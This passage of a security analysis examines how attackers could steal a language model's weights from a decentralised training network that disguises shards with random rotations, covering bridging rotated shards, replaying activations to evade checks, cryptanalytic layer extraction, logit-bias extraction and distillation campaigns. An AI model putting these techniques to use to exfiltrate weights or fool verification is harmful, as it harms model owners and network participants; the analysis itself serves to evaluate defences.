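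Rounding makes the equation slightly inexact, so the attacker uses least squares to find the B that brings X(t)B as close as possible to X(t′). If the attacker knows that B is a rotation or reflection, they can use orthogonal Procrustes. This method splits X(t)ᵀX(t′) into PΣQᵀ, where P and Q are orthogonal and Σ only stretches, then drops Σ to get B = PQᵀ. At this width, an ordinary computer needs only seconds to do this. Long and colleagues accept that the excludability ratio would then be close to zero.

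Long and colleagues consider the attack impractical because the network draws its inputs from a very large dataset and sends them to random replicas, so the attacker would almost never see the same text twice. This is a reasonable argument for training, but they do not discuss an attacker who buys access while the network is serving customers. Such an attacker could send the same long prompt each time they held a new stage, repeating it until it passed through their node. With ten replicas per stage, this would take about ten tries per stage, or 320 prompts for the whole model.

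The attacker could recognise the prompt even at a middle stage that receives no text, because a rotation doesn't change the length of a token's activations or the angles between different tokens' activations. In the small example, (−1, 2) and (1, −2) both have a length of about 2.24.

Other people's prompts might also work. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a service puts the same instructions at the start of every query, those instructions produce the same activations each time, apart from the rotation. The network could prevent exact matches by putting random text before each prompt, but this would take extra computation and might affect the answers.

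Long and colleagues consider an attacker who forces the activations to match. This attacker needs a node at the same or an earlier stage at both times, t and t′. At time t, the node ignores its real input and sends FV(t), where V(t) is its last weight matrix and F is a fixed table of numbers. At time t′, it sends FV(t′). Because V contains all the rotations so far, these are the same false activations before and after the morphing. Later stages process them as if the same text had arrived twice, which produces a matching pair at the boundary the attacker wants to bridge.

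Long and colleagues suggest comparing each node's activations with its earlier ones and with those of other replicas. They expect the network to catch and expel the attacker before the second attempt. A table of arbitrary numbers would probably stand out, but the attacker could save real activations at time t and send them again at t′. Since the attacker has held this stage at both times, they can compare V(t) with V(t′), calculate how the outgoing activations have rotated, and rotate the saved ones to match. The replayed activations would then have the distribution expected for that stage. To detect the replay, somebody would have to recompute the node's output from its actual input. Long and colleagues assume the network verifies work in this or a similar way, but Long's 2024 paper found no effective method for large training runs beyond spot checks.

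### Retraining the mismatched shards

An attacker who can't calculate the bridges can instead train the mismatched model on ordinary text. To measure how much training this takes, Long and colleagues used two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one released by Meta and one they trained from scratch on the web dataset FineWeb. They treated each of the 16 layers as a stage and combined layers from different morphing steps, so that the layers were mismatched at all 15 boundaries.

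The combined models started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Long and colleagues then trained all the weights on FineWeb and compared how much training this took with how much a new model needed to reach the same perplexity.

| Target perplexity | Cost after rotations | Cost after rotations with stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 60% of training from scratch | Similar, or slightly more for larger stretches |
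| 17 | About 80% | About the same as training from scratch |

Meta's original model has a perplexity of about 19 on this dataset, so a perplexity of 20 is close to a full repair by that measure. The mismatched weights were still useful, but their advantage shrank as the target became harder.

Perplexity on FineWeb is a poor measure of whether the attacker has recovered Meta's model. The model trained from scratch reached a perplexity of 17 after 20 billion tokens, beating Meta's model on FineWeb, but Meta had trained on a much wider variety of data. The repaired model may lack abilities that this test does not measure. But if matching the perplexity is enough, the attacker could ignore the shards and train a small model on FineWeb.

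The experiment is also close to the worst case for an attacker, because every layer came from a different time. A real stage usually contains several layers, which fit together if the attacker copied the whole stage at once. Pluralis-8B had 32 layers in seven stages, so a morphed version would have at most six broken boundaries, and each stage would contain about four or five layers that still fit together.

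Long and colleagues don't report how much training models with fewer broken boundaries need. They did search for the best learning rate between 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning Llama, and 0.0003, which is typical for training it from scratch. The best rate was close to the from-scratch rate when many boundaries were broken, and closer to the fine-tuning rate when only a few were. This suggests that a model with a few broken boundaries needs adjustment more than retraining, so the training required could be far below 60%.

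The damage affects only the boundaries between stages, so instead of retraining all the weights, an attacker could freeze the stages, insert an adjustable matrix at each boundary, and train only those matrices. For the 15 boundaries of Llama 3.2 1B, the matrices would have 15 × 2,048², or about 63 million, parameters, roughly a twentieth of the model. For six boundaries at Pluralis-8B's width, they would have 157 million, less than 2% of the model.

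As with training a replacement for a missing stage, most of the savings would have to come from using less text, because freezing the layers saves only about a third of the compute per token. But the training might get stuck. If all the boundaries are wrong, the error signal has to pass through a series of scrambled layers to reach the first one, whereas with a single broken boundary it would pass only through layers that work. Long and colleagues report no test of frozen stages, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about this attack.

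### Nodes that keep the matrices

The protocol requires nodes to delete each random matrix T after using it, but nobody can check that they do. A node can also recover T without saving it, by solving for it from its old weight matrix V and its new one, VT. No secure way of delivering T would prevent this as long as nodes can read their own weights.

A node can therefore bridge any two moments at both of its boundaries for as long as it stays at one stage, which reduces the number of nodes an attacker needs. Suppose a model has 32 stages and the attacker has permanent nodes at the 16 even-numbered ones. Each of the 31 boundaries touches one of these nodes, so the attacker can bridge them all for as long as the nodes stay. A seventeenth node then collects the odd-numbered stages one at a time. It can collect them at different times because the permanent nodes' records can bring old copies up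 to date. With random placement, the seventeenth node needs about 108 assignments on average. Without these records, an attacker relying on permanent places would need a node at each of the 32 stages.

A coalition could do the same with people who joined honestly. With ten replicas per stage, each T reaches 20 nodes, and a single record is enough for that boundary. The chance that all 31 boundaries have at least one record-keeper at a given moment is about 4% if 10% of nodes keep records, and 98% if 30% do. The records would make old shards useful again, including those of people who left long ago, but they would have to cover the whole period since those people left. If there were a gap, someone who had held the same stage before and after it could calculate the missing part.

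The network could keep nodes' records short by moving the nodes regularly, but each move would give a node another shard. The records also can't undo ordinary learning, so during training an old shard would fit only as well as it would have without morphing.

### Matching statistics instead of inputs

Even an attacker who never sees the same input twice and was absent between two captures might be able to estimate the bridge matrix. They would need a large sample of activations from each capture, produced by similar kinds of text. The changed weights don't reveal which rotation the nodes used, but nodes also receive activations, and a rotation leaves a recognisable pattern in them.

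Suppose a model's activations are two numbers wide, with a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. Later, the attacker finds a variance of 1 horizontally and 9 vertically. The direction with the larger variance must have turned by 90 degrees, but a clockwise turn, an anticlockwise turn or a reflection could each explain the change. The attacker can use the average activation to tell these apart. If it was (1, 2) before and is (−2, 1) now, only an anticlockwise quarter turn fits.

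The general version uses the covariance matrix C, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how the numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors are the main directions of variation, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. After the change, the covariance matrix becomes

C′ = BᵀCB.

If B is a rotation, the eigenvalues stay the same and the eigenvectors turn. The attacker can sort both sets of eigenvectors by eigenvalue and pair them up. If the columns of A are the old eigenvectors and those of A′ are the new ones, then

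B = ADA′ᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. These signs are unknown because an eigenvector and its opposite describe the same line. With 2,048 directions there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations, but the attacker can work out each sign separately. If the average along one direction was 0.3 and is now −0.3, that sign has flipped. Where the average is near zero, the attacker could check whether the activations have a longer tail on one side. Only a direction with activations symmetric around zero would give no clue.

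Similar eigenvalues are a more serious obstacle. If two directions have exactly the same variance, their eigenvectors can be any two perpendicular directions in the same plane, so the attacker can't pair them up. If the variances are close, small sampling errors have a similar effect.

Suppose the largest of the 2,048 eigenvalues is 10,000 times the smallest, and each is about 0.45% larger than the next. Each estimated direction would then be off by about 20 degrees with a million independent, normally distributed samples, and by about 4 degrees with 38 million. A node in Pluralis-8B handled roughly 10,000 tokens per second, so it would see 38 million in about an hour. If the network morphed the weights during that time, the node could use the matrices it received to convert the whole sample to the coordinates of a single step. But tokens from the same text are not independent, so 38 million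 of them are less informative than 38 million independent samples, and many real eigenvalues may be closer together.

Changes in the data would add further errors. Customers may ask for more code on weekdays and more stories at weekends, which changes the covariance even if the weights stay the same. During training, the weights also change between the two samples. The method should therefore work best on a finished model with steady traffic.

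Even an imperfect estimate could be a useful starting point. The attacker could insert the estimated matrices, freeze the stages and train only the matrices, which might take much less text than starting from random rotations. All of this follows from the mathematics of rotations, and Long and colleagues do not test it. An experiment on an open model would need only one machine, which could create two sets of morphed activations from different texts and try to align them.

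Stretches would make this attack harder because they change the eigenvalues, so covariance alone can identify the bridge only up to an unknown rotation. But stretches large enough to matter between two captures may also harm the model, as the training tests showed for ε of 0.1 and above. Stretches also wouldn't stop an attacker who sees the same input twice, because least squares works for any invertible matrix.

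### Attacks on other schemes that disguise weights

Phone makers and app developers have a similar problem when they put a valuable model on a customer's device. The device's protected processor is too slow to run the whole model, so it sends most of the work to an ordinary GPU, whose memory the customer can read. Some schemes disguise the weights before sending them, and the protected processor corrects the results.

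These disguises have a poor record. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) attacked ShadowNet, a scheme that rearranges and transforms the weights, in tests on image-recognition models. They used a public model similar to the hidden one as a guide and recovered 95% of the disguised weights. On average, the stolen models were as accurate as those made from unprotected weights.

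Newer schemes for language models have also failed quickly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, broke several disguises by comparing the directions of the disguised weight vectors with those in a public model, then proposed ArrowCloak, a new disguise that hides the directions. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak without querying the model or using any data for fine-tuning. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a scheme that hides the order of the weights and reuses a fixed set of random noise. The attack solves one layer at a time from the input onward, using each solved layer as the starting point for the next.

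Changing a model's disguise often, as morphing does, can help an attacker even though it is meant to protect the model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven published schemes use combinations of the same four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a simple pattern to the whole matrix. Their attack compares at least four differently disguised copies of the same weights. It first matches the columns across copies, then finds and removes the added patterns. It then aligns the result with the public model that the hidden one came from, and fine-tunes it with at most 1% of the original task data.

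This attack was tested on five of the published schemes and on a combination of all four operations, using models with 86 million to 1.54 billion weights.

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Unprotected weights | 91.1% |
| Disguised weights, depending on the scheme | 90.0–90.6% |
| Only the public model and the task data | 62.5% |

One of the broken schemes was LoRO, which adds a simple pattern and changes it regularly. Xiong and colleagues (2025) had reported in *LoRO* that it limited the success of model theft to 0.94 times a baseline, presumably a fully hidden model. When Zhou and colleagues tested it, copies of LoRO-protected models were on average 1.45 times as accurate as copies made without the weights.

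None of these results directly breaks the rotations used in morphing. On-device schemes avoid dense rotations, which mix every column with every other, because undoing them would take the protected processor about as much work as running the layer itself. A network of nodes avoids this extra work because the next stage's weights already contain the inverse. Zhou and colleagues also designed a disguise that mixes a few columns and rows at a time, which reduced their attack's average accuracy to 62.2%, no better than having no weights. However, they did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they explicitly avoid claiming that it is secure in general.

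The attacks on devices also start from a public model closely related to the hidden one, which may not exist for a model that a network trained from scratch. But attackers inside a network have information the device attacks do not use. They receive the matrices that change the weights, they can hold the same stage twice, and they may be able to send the same prompt through the network as often as they like.

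## Recovering a layer's weights from its inputs and outputs

An attacker may be able to rebuild a stage that none of their nodes has held. If they control a node before the stage and a node after it, they see some of the stage's input and output activations. With ten replicas per stage and random routes, about one micro-batch in a hundred passes through both nodes. Where trainers relay the activations, as in SWARM, a trainer can collect these input-output pairs without controlling a node at any stage.

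### Solving a linear layer

The simplest target is a linear layer, which only multiplies its input by a matrix W. Suppose the layer's inputs and outputs each have two numbers, and the attacker sees an input of (1, 1) produce (5, 0) and an input of (1, 2) produce (8, −1). The inputs differ by (0, 1), so (0, 1) must produce (8, −1) − (5, 0) = (3, −1), which is the second row of W. The input (1, 1) produces the sum of the two rows, so the first row is (5, 0) − (3, −1) = (2, 1).

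The two inputs must be independent. An input of (2, 2) would have produced (10, 0), which the attacker could have predicted from the first pair. As with a bridge matrix, d independent pairs determine a d × d matrix. In the set-up that Long and colleagues consider for Llama 3.2 1B, a single batch gives the attacker 4,096 pairs, one per token. That is twice the 2,048 required for a linear layer of the model's width.

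The extra pairs help because real activations contain rounding errors, which distort the recovered weights most when the inputs are similar. If the second input had been (1, 1.1), the output would have been (5.3, −0.1). Rounding to whole numbers gives (5, 0), the same as the first output, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that the second row of W is zero.

### Kinks in a ReLU network

Several linear layers with nothing between them are equivalent to a single matrix, so neural networks put nonlinear functions between their layers. Without these functions, the attacker could solve for that matrix directly. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network is still linear within small regions of its input, but each region has a different matrix.

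The borders between regions reveal the individual weights. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(2a + b − 4), and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. When 2a + b is below 4, the unit contributes nothing. Above 4, the output rises by 6 for every increase of 1 in a, and by 3 for every increase of 1 in b. An attacker who finds this border learns where the threshold lies and that a counts twice as much as b. In a network with many units, the attacker also has to work out on which side of each border the unit is active.

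Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used such kinks to copy a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters. This took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million. For a network with 4,000 parameters, about 370,000 queries brought the largest error below one part in a trillion.

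Finding the active sides originally required an exponential-time search. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a polynomial-time method, which they demonstrated on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

Much of the newer work tries to recover weights using only the label a classifier chooses. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes such an attack, which took several hours on one processor core for 100,000 parameters. *Normal Alignment* (2026) finds the active sides in a network with eight hidden layers of 64 units, for which an earlier label-only method would have needed 2⁵² guesses. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) carries out every step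 from labels alone. Its copies agree with the originals on over 98% of random inputs, but the networks have only 16 units per layer. Some results also depend on access to the target's internals. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) uses the target's gradients for part of the attack on one of its networks.

Nodes on either side of a stage see every number in its output, which makes recovering its weights easier in one respect. But the stage is about a thousand times larger than the 1.2-million-parameter classifier, and it contains attention, which these methods can't handle.

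### A block from a language model

Shi and Fu (2026) ran the experiments closest to a transformer stage, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. They recovered the weights of feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, from models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each unit in these blocks computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth function such as SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other.

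With one number in and one number out, such a unit computes o × SiLU(gx) × ux, where g, u and o are its weights. If g is 2, u is 3 and o is 1, an input of 1 gives 5.28 and an input of −1 gives 0.72. If g is −2 instead, the same inputs give −0.72 and −5.28. The difference between the two outputs is 4.57 in both cases, so it depends on the size of the weights but not on the sign of g. The sum is 6 in the first case and −6 in the second, so it shows the sign of g.

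A real block has thousands of units, each with its own direction in a high-dimensional input space. Shi and Fu first find these directions by making several small changes to the input and measuring the curvature of the output. They then use the differences between outputs at x and −x to estimate the sizes, and the sums of those outputs to find the signs.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the attack copied parts of six Qwen3-0.6B blocks with median errors below one part in 100,000. These copies covered all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The attack took up to 28.5 million queries. A copy of a complete Gemma block had a median error of about 0.5%. In tests on part of one Qwen block, lower precision made the attack less accurate.

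| Arithmetic | Median error of the copy |
|---|---|
| 64-bit throughout | 0.08% |
| 64-bit, with outputs rounded to 32 bits | 0.8% |
| 64-bit, with outputs rounded to FP16, a 16-bit format | 1.9% |
| 64-bit, with outputs rounded to BF16, a coarser 16-bit format | 8.0% |
| BF16 throughout | 4.6% |

The last test also used more outputs and an extra refinement step, so its lower error doesn't mean that rounding every step helps the attacker. Only 2.2% of the weights recovered in that test matched the originals exactly.

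Rounding matters so much because the attacker estimates curvature by dividing small differences by an even smaller number. With steps of 0.003, Shi and Fu divide by 0.000036, so an error of 0.0001 in one output changes the estimate by almost 3. With 16-bit outputs, Shi and Fu used steps of 5 or more, which is larger than the typical input size of about 4 in their high-precision tests. A network that checked its activations might detect changes that large.

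Shi and Fu could send any input directly to the block and read its output. Neighbours of a normal stage can't do this, because a stage in Pluralis-8B contains four or five layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. They see only what enters the first layer and what leaves the last. This is a reason not to split a model into very small stages. With more stages, an attacker must collect more shards, but a stage with only one feed-forward block would give its neighbours almost exactly the access Shi and Fu needed.

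### Different weights with the same function

Inputs and outputs alone don't always determine the original weights. In the ReLU example, the output would be the same if the unit computed ReLU(4a + 2b − 8) and the next layer multiplied by 1.5 instead of 3. Swapping two units, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues prove in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that in common transformer designs, rotating the activations between layers and adjusting the weights to match leaves every output the same, a fact that morphing relies on.

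None of this protects a model from theft, because a thief can use a working replacement stage with different weights. Attackers on both sides of a stage see its inputs and outputs in the coordinates that the neighbouring stages use, so a replacement that maps those inputs to those outputs will fit.

### The last layer of commercial models

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of commercial language models using only ordinary customer access. This layer multiplies the last activations by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

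Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, the activations are one number wide, and the layer's weights are 2, 1 and −1. An activation of 2 gives scores of 4, 2 and −2, and an activation of 3 gives 6, 3 and −3. The scores are always in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1, so a customer can work out the weights except for a common factor. In a real model, the activation width h is much smaller than the vocabulary. After more than h different prompts, each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. The customer can use this to find h and to work out the weight matrix except for an unknown h × h factor.

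OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with the token that was already the most likely. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final matrices of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They estimated that the same attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not carry it out. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before the final one.

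OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned, though customers could still use it to influence which token the model chose. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, describes the same change. The change made the attack more expensive but not impossible, because an attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that this method can still be used with OpenAI's interface.

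Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found that OpenAI was the only major provider still giving access to log probabilities, and only for a few models. According to an error message quoted in a later forum discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support them. But hiding the probabilities may not prevent extraction if customers can still set a bias. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted the final layer of a small model from its token choices alone, again except for an unknown matrix factor.

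Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to narrow down that factor from outside would cost over $150,000. They also estimate that the calculation for a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years.

An attacker who ran the node just before the last stage of a decentralised network could avoid this problem, because they would know the activations that produced the scores. Suppose the last stage contained only the final normalization and matrix, and the network gave customers log probabilities. The attacker could then buy access, match the log probabilities to the activations, and solve for the matrix as for any linear layer. A network can prevent this by returning only text and by putting several transformer layers in its last stage.

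### Training a substitute stage

When a stage is too complicated to solve exactly, attackers can train a copy. The architecture is public, so they build a stage of the same shape with random weights, give it the inputs they have observed, and adjust its weights until its outputs match the original's.

Training a copy of a missing stage on its saved inputs and outputs takes much less compute than training a replacement on ordinary text, because the attackers run only the new stage. In a model with ten equal stages, this takes 10% of the compute per token of full training, compared with 57% for training a new fifth stage between frozen ones. If the copy needed a tenth of the original tokens, it would take 1% of the original compute.

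It might need far fewer, because each token gives the attackers many numbers to match instead of a single next token. A stage with five layers of Pluralis-8B's width would have about 1.6 billion weights, and the attackers would need at least one output number per weight. Shi and Fu used about 800 for every weight they recovered in their smaller Qwen test, where 9.9 million queries returned 128 numbers each.

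Pluralis' compression makes the attackers' task harder. At a hundredfold reduction, each token gives them only about 51 independent output numbers instead of 5,120.

| | Without compression | With hundredfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed at 1 number per weight | 307,000 | 31 million |
| Tokens needed at 800 numbers per weight | 250 million | 25 billion |
| Compute for one pass over the larger sample, compared with the Pluralis-8B run | 0.007% | 0.8% |

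These figures are only rough estimates, because Shi and Fu chose their inputs and copied a simpler block. A copy trained on ordinary activations might need more data or several passes. But even if the compute in the last row were ten times higher, replacing one stage would take less than a tenth of the compute used for the original training.

Collecting the data may be the harder part. If each stage has 16 nodes, attackers with one node on each side of the target stage would see both its input and output for about 1 in 256 sequences, or 2 billion of Pluralis-8B's 500 billion training tokens. With four nodes on each side, they would see 31 billion. But the target's weights change during training, so older pairs come from an earlier version of the stage. A finished model is easier to copy because its weights stay the same, and attackers can keep collecting pairs for as long as the network serves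 customers.

Morphing does not prevent this attack, because the nodes on either side can use the matrices they receive to convert input-output pairs from different morphing steps to the coordinates of one step.

The same approach could replace many stages at once. In a model with 32 stages, attackers with permanent nodes at the 16 even-numbered stages would see the output of every odd-numbered stage. They would also see the input of every odd-numbered stage except the first, whose input is the text. They would never need to rejoin under another name. Training substitutes for the 16 odd-numbered stages would take half the original compute if it used all the original tokens, or 5% if it used a tenth of them.

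It also weakens the protection Pluralis gained by keeping the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B for itself. The compression requires every node to have the text, so a node at the second stage has both the input and the output of the first. Outsiders could replace the last stage by training new layers to predict the text from the activations they had sent to it. The two reserved stages contain 12 of the model's 32 layers, so replacing both would take about 38% as much compute per token as full training. Outsiders would still have to pool the weights of the five middle stages.

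A model with several substitutes may be worse than tests of each one suggest, because their errors can add up. If copies of the toy network's second and third layers have weights of 3.03 and 0.505, each is 1% too high, and the model's output is 2% too high. With 16 such errors in the same direction, the output would be 17% too high, but independent errors would partly cancel and typically come to about 4%. Attackers can limit the problem by training the substitutes in order, so that each one learns to produce the original layer's correct output from the slightly wrong activations of the copies before it. Briefly training the whole model could then remove some of the remaining error.

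Recovering a layer's weights may not be easy, even in small networks. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) describes an attack on two image classifiers. The attack had access to gradients, hidden activations and even the original parameters for part of the work, but the copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images. This is far above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, and the attack beat the paper's distillation baseline on three measures, but a customer would still notice the difference between a copy and the original.

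None of these results comes from a live decentralised run. A useful test would be to train a substitute for one stage of an open model, using only the compressed activations its neighbours would receive, and measure how much text is needed to restore the model's performance.

### Backward signals and chosen inputs

During training, the attackers also see the backward signals that enter and leave the target stage. In the 2 × 2 example, an error signal of (1, 0) would come back as (2, 3), the first column of W, and a signal of (0, 1) would come back as (1, −1), the second column.

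For a nonlinear stage, each backward signal shows how one combination of outputs would respond to small changes in every input. At a width of 2,048, an attacker using only forward passes would have to change each of the 2,048 inputs separately to learn the same thing. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which access to gradients was enough to copy a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit. An attacker training a substitute could also train it to match the original's backward signals.

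Pluralis' compression removes most of this extra information by keeping only about 1% of the numbers in each backward signal. Once training ends, there are no backward signals.

Random noise would be a weaker defence. Attackers can reduce its effect about tenfold by averaging over a hundred times as many input-output pairs, while the noise still affects each of the network's answers in full.

Most exact attacks also need inputs that ordinary text would not produce. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) states the usual assumptions that the attacker can send any input and see the complete output. A node before the target stage could send such inputs as false activations, but these would disrupt training or customers' answers, and a spot check might expose them. Compression also limits the node to sending about 51 numbers per token, and the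 embeddings supply the rest.

Attackers who passively record a layer's inputs and outputs see only the activations that real text produces. If no text ever pushes 2a + b above 4, they can't discover the unit that computes ReLU(2a + b − 4). Their substitute would work without that unit until an unusual request activated it. So a copy trained on everyday conversations might fail at a rare language or an advanced proof. The attackers could fill such gaps by buying access and sending prompts on those subjects, without any node breaking the rules.

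## Copying the model through its outputs

A network that sells access to a language model has to give customers the model's answers. Anyone who collects enough of these answers can copy the model by distillation, which means training a new model (the student) to give answers similar to those of the original (the teacher). Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different size and design.

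Morphing doesn't interfere with distillation, because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. An attacker can combine answers from before and after a morphing step in one training set. Long and colleagues mention attacks through a model's outputs but set them aside, because they study attackers who join the network rather than customers who query the model. Distillation may well be the cheapest attack, so the excludability ratio has to include it.

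### Learning from probabilities and from text

At each position, the teacher gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one token. An imitator may see all the probabilities or only the chosen token.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "rain", "snow" and "fog". The teacher's probabilities p are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's probabilities q are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With the teacher's full probabilities, the imitator trains the student to reduce

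loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v),

where the sum runs over every token v. Here it is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1.39 + 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.90. The lowest possible value is 0.80, which the student reaches when q equals p.

With text alone, the imitator knows only the token y that the teacher picked, and the loss is

loss = −ln q(y).

If the teacher picked "rain", this loss is 0.69, and the student could reduce it to 0 by giving "rain" a probability of 100%. The two losses therefore push the student's scores for the three tokens by different amounts.

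| | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Push from the full probabilities | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Push from one sampled "rain" | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The full probabilities show that the student is nearly right about snow and badly wrong about fog. A single sample doesn't show this difference. Over many samples, the average update matches the one from the full probabilities, but estimating fog's 10% probability to within roughly a percentage point would take about 900 answers to this prompt. In practice, the student also learns from similar prompts, so it doesn't need that many answers to each one.

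### How close students get to their teachers

A model's text outputs alone can transfer a lot of its ability to another model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained other developers' open models on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model, R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for R1 and three of the models trained this way.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Easier maths (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
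|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

On easier maths, even the 7-billion-weight student almost matched its teacher, R1. On science and programming, the largest student was still about nine points behind R1, and the smallest got less than half as many answers right.

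If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass of the extra training with the 32-billion-weight student took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.02% of the compute for R1's base model. Distillation needed so little compute because the student started from Qwen2.5-32B, which someone else had already trained. By the same rule of thumb, that training had taken slightly more compute than training R1's base.

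A few examples can be enough to teach a good starting model a narrow skill. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model went from solving 8 of 30 AIME problems to solving 15, and to 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. Such a small dataset probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

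These tests have short, checkable answers and cover subjects close to the training examples, so they are weak evidence of how well a model handles long tasks with tools, which are a large part of what customers now pay for. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab without its own training pipeline for a skill can make huge gains by copying the leader in that area, but most distillation just uses a model to process and refine existing data.

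### What developers say about imitators

Several American developers say competitors are distilling their models on a large scale. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The table adds claims reported by Lawfare, MeriTalk and IBTimes UK (*DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

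| Date in 2026 | Who makes the claim | Whom they accuse | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| February | Google | Not stated | 100,000 queries in one attack on Gemini |
| 8 September | Three US agencies: CISA, the NSA and the FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
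| 30 September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot, for the core of the activity | Related activity by more than 15,000 users |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and had it grade other answers. Those grades can then guide a student model's training by trial and error. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

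The accused and the Chinese government dispute much of this. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce who called the US allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports a Chinese accusation against US firms.

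Outsiders can't check the claims, because nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data. IBTimes UK relays an October report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, but points out that similar outputs don't prove copying. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since it competes with these labs and says the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Even if the counts of how much data the labs took are right, they don't show how much the labs' models gained from it.

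### What nodes can collect while serving customers

A company that sells access to a model decides what leaves its servers, but in a network, participants' machines run the steps that such a company would keep private.

The node at the first stage receives the customer's prompt. It also sees the whole answer, including any reasoning that the network hides from the customer, because each new token goes back to the first stage as input. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling such reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers. The node at the last stage calculates the probability of every possible next token, which few commercial services still give to customers. One person who runs both nodes, or two people who cooperate, can match the nodes' records to get prompts, answers and probabilities together.

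With Pluralis' compression, a node at the last stage is enough on its own, because every stage already has the text.

Suppose a network serves ten billion tokens a day and has ten replicas of its last stage, so that each of these nodes handles a billion. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would total 32 billion tokens, which one node would handle in 32 days. Without compression, about one request in a hundred would pass through both nodes in a given pair at the two ends, so the pair would need 320 days. Saving the 50 most likely tokens takes about 300 bytes per position, so the whole collection would fit in 10 terabytes.

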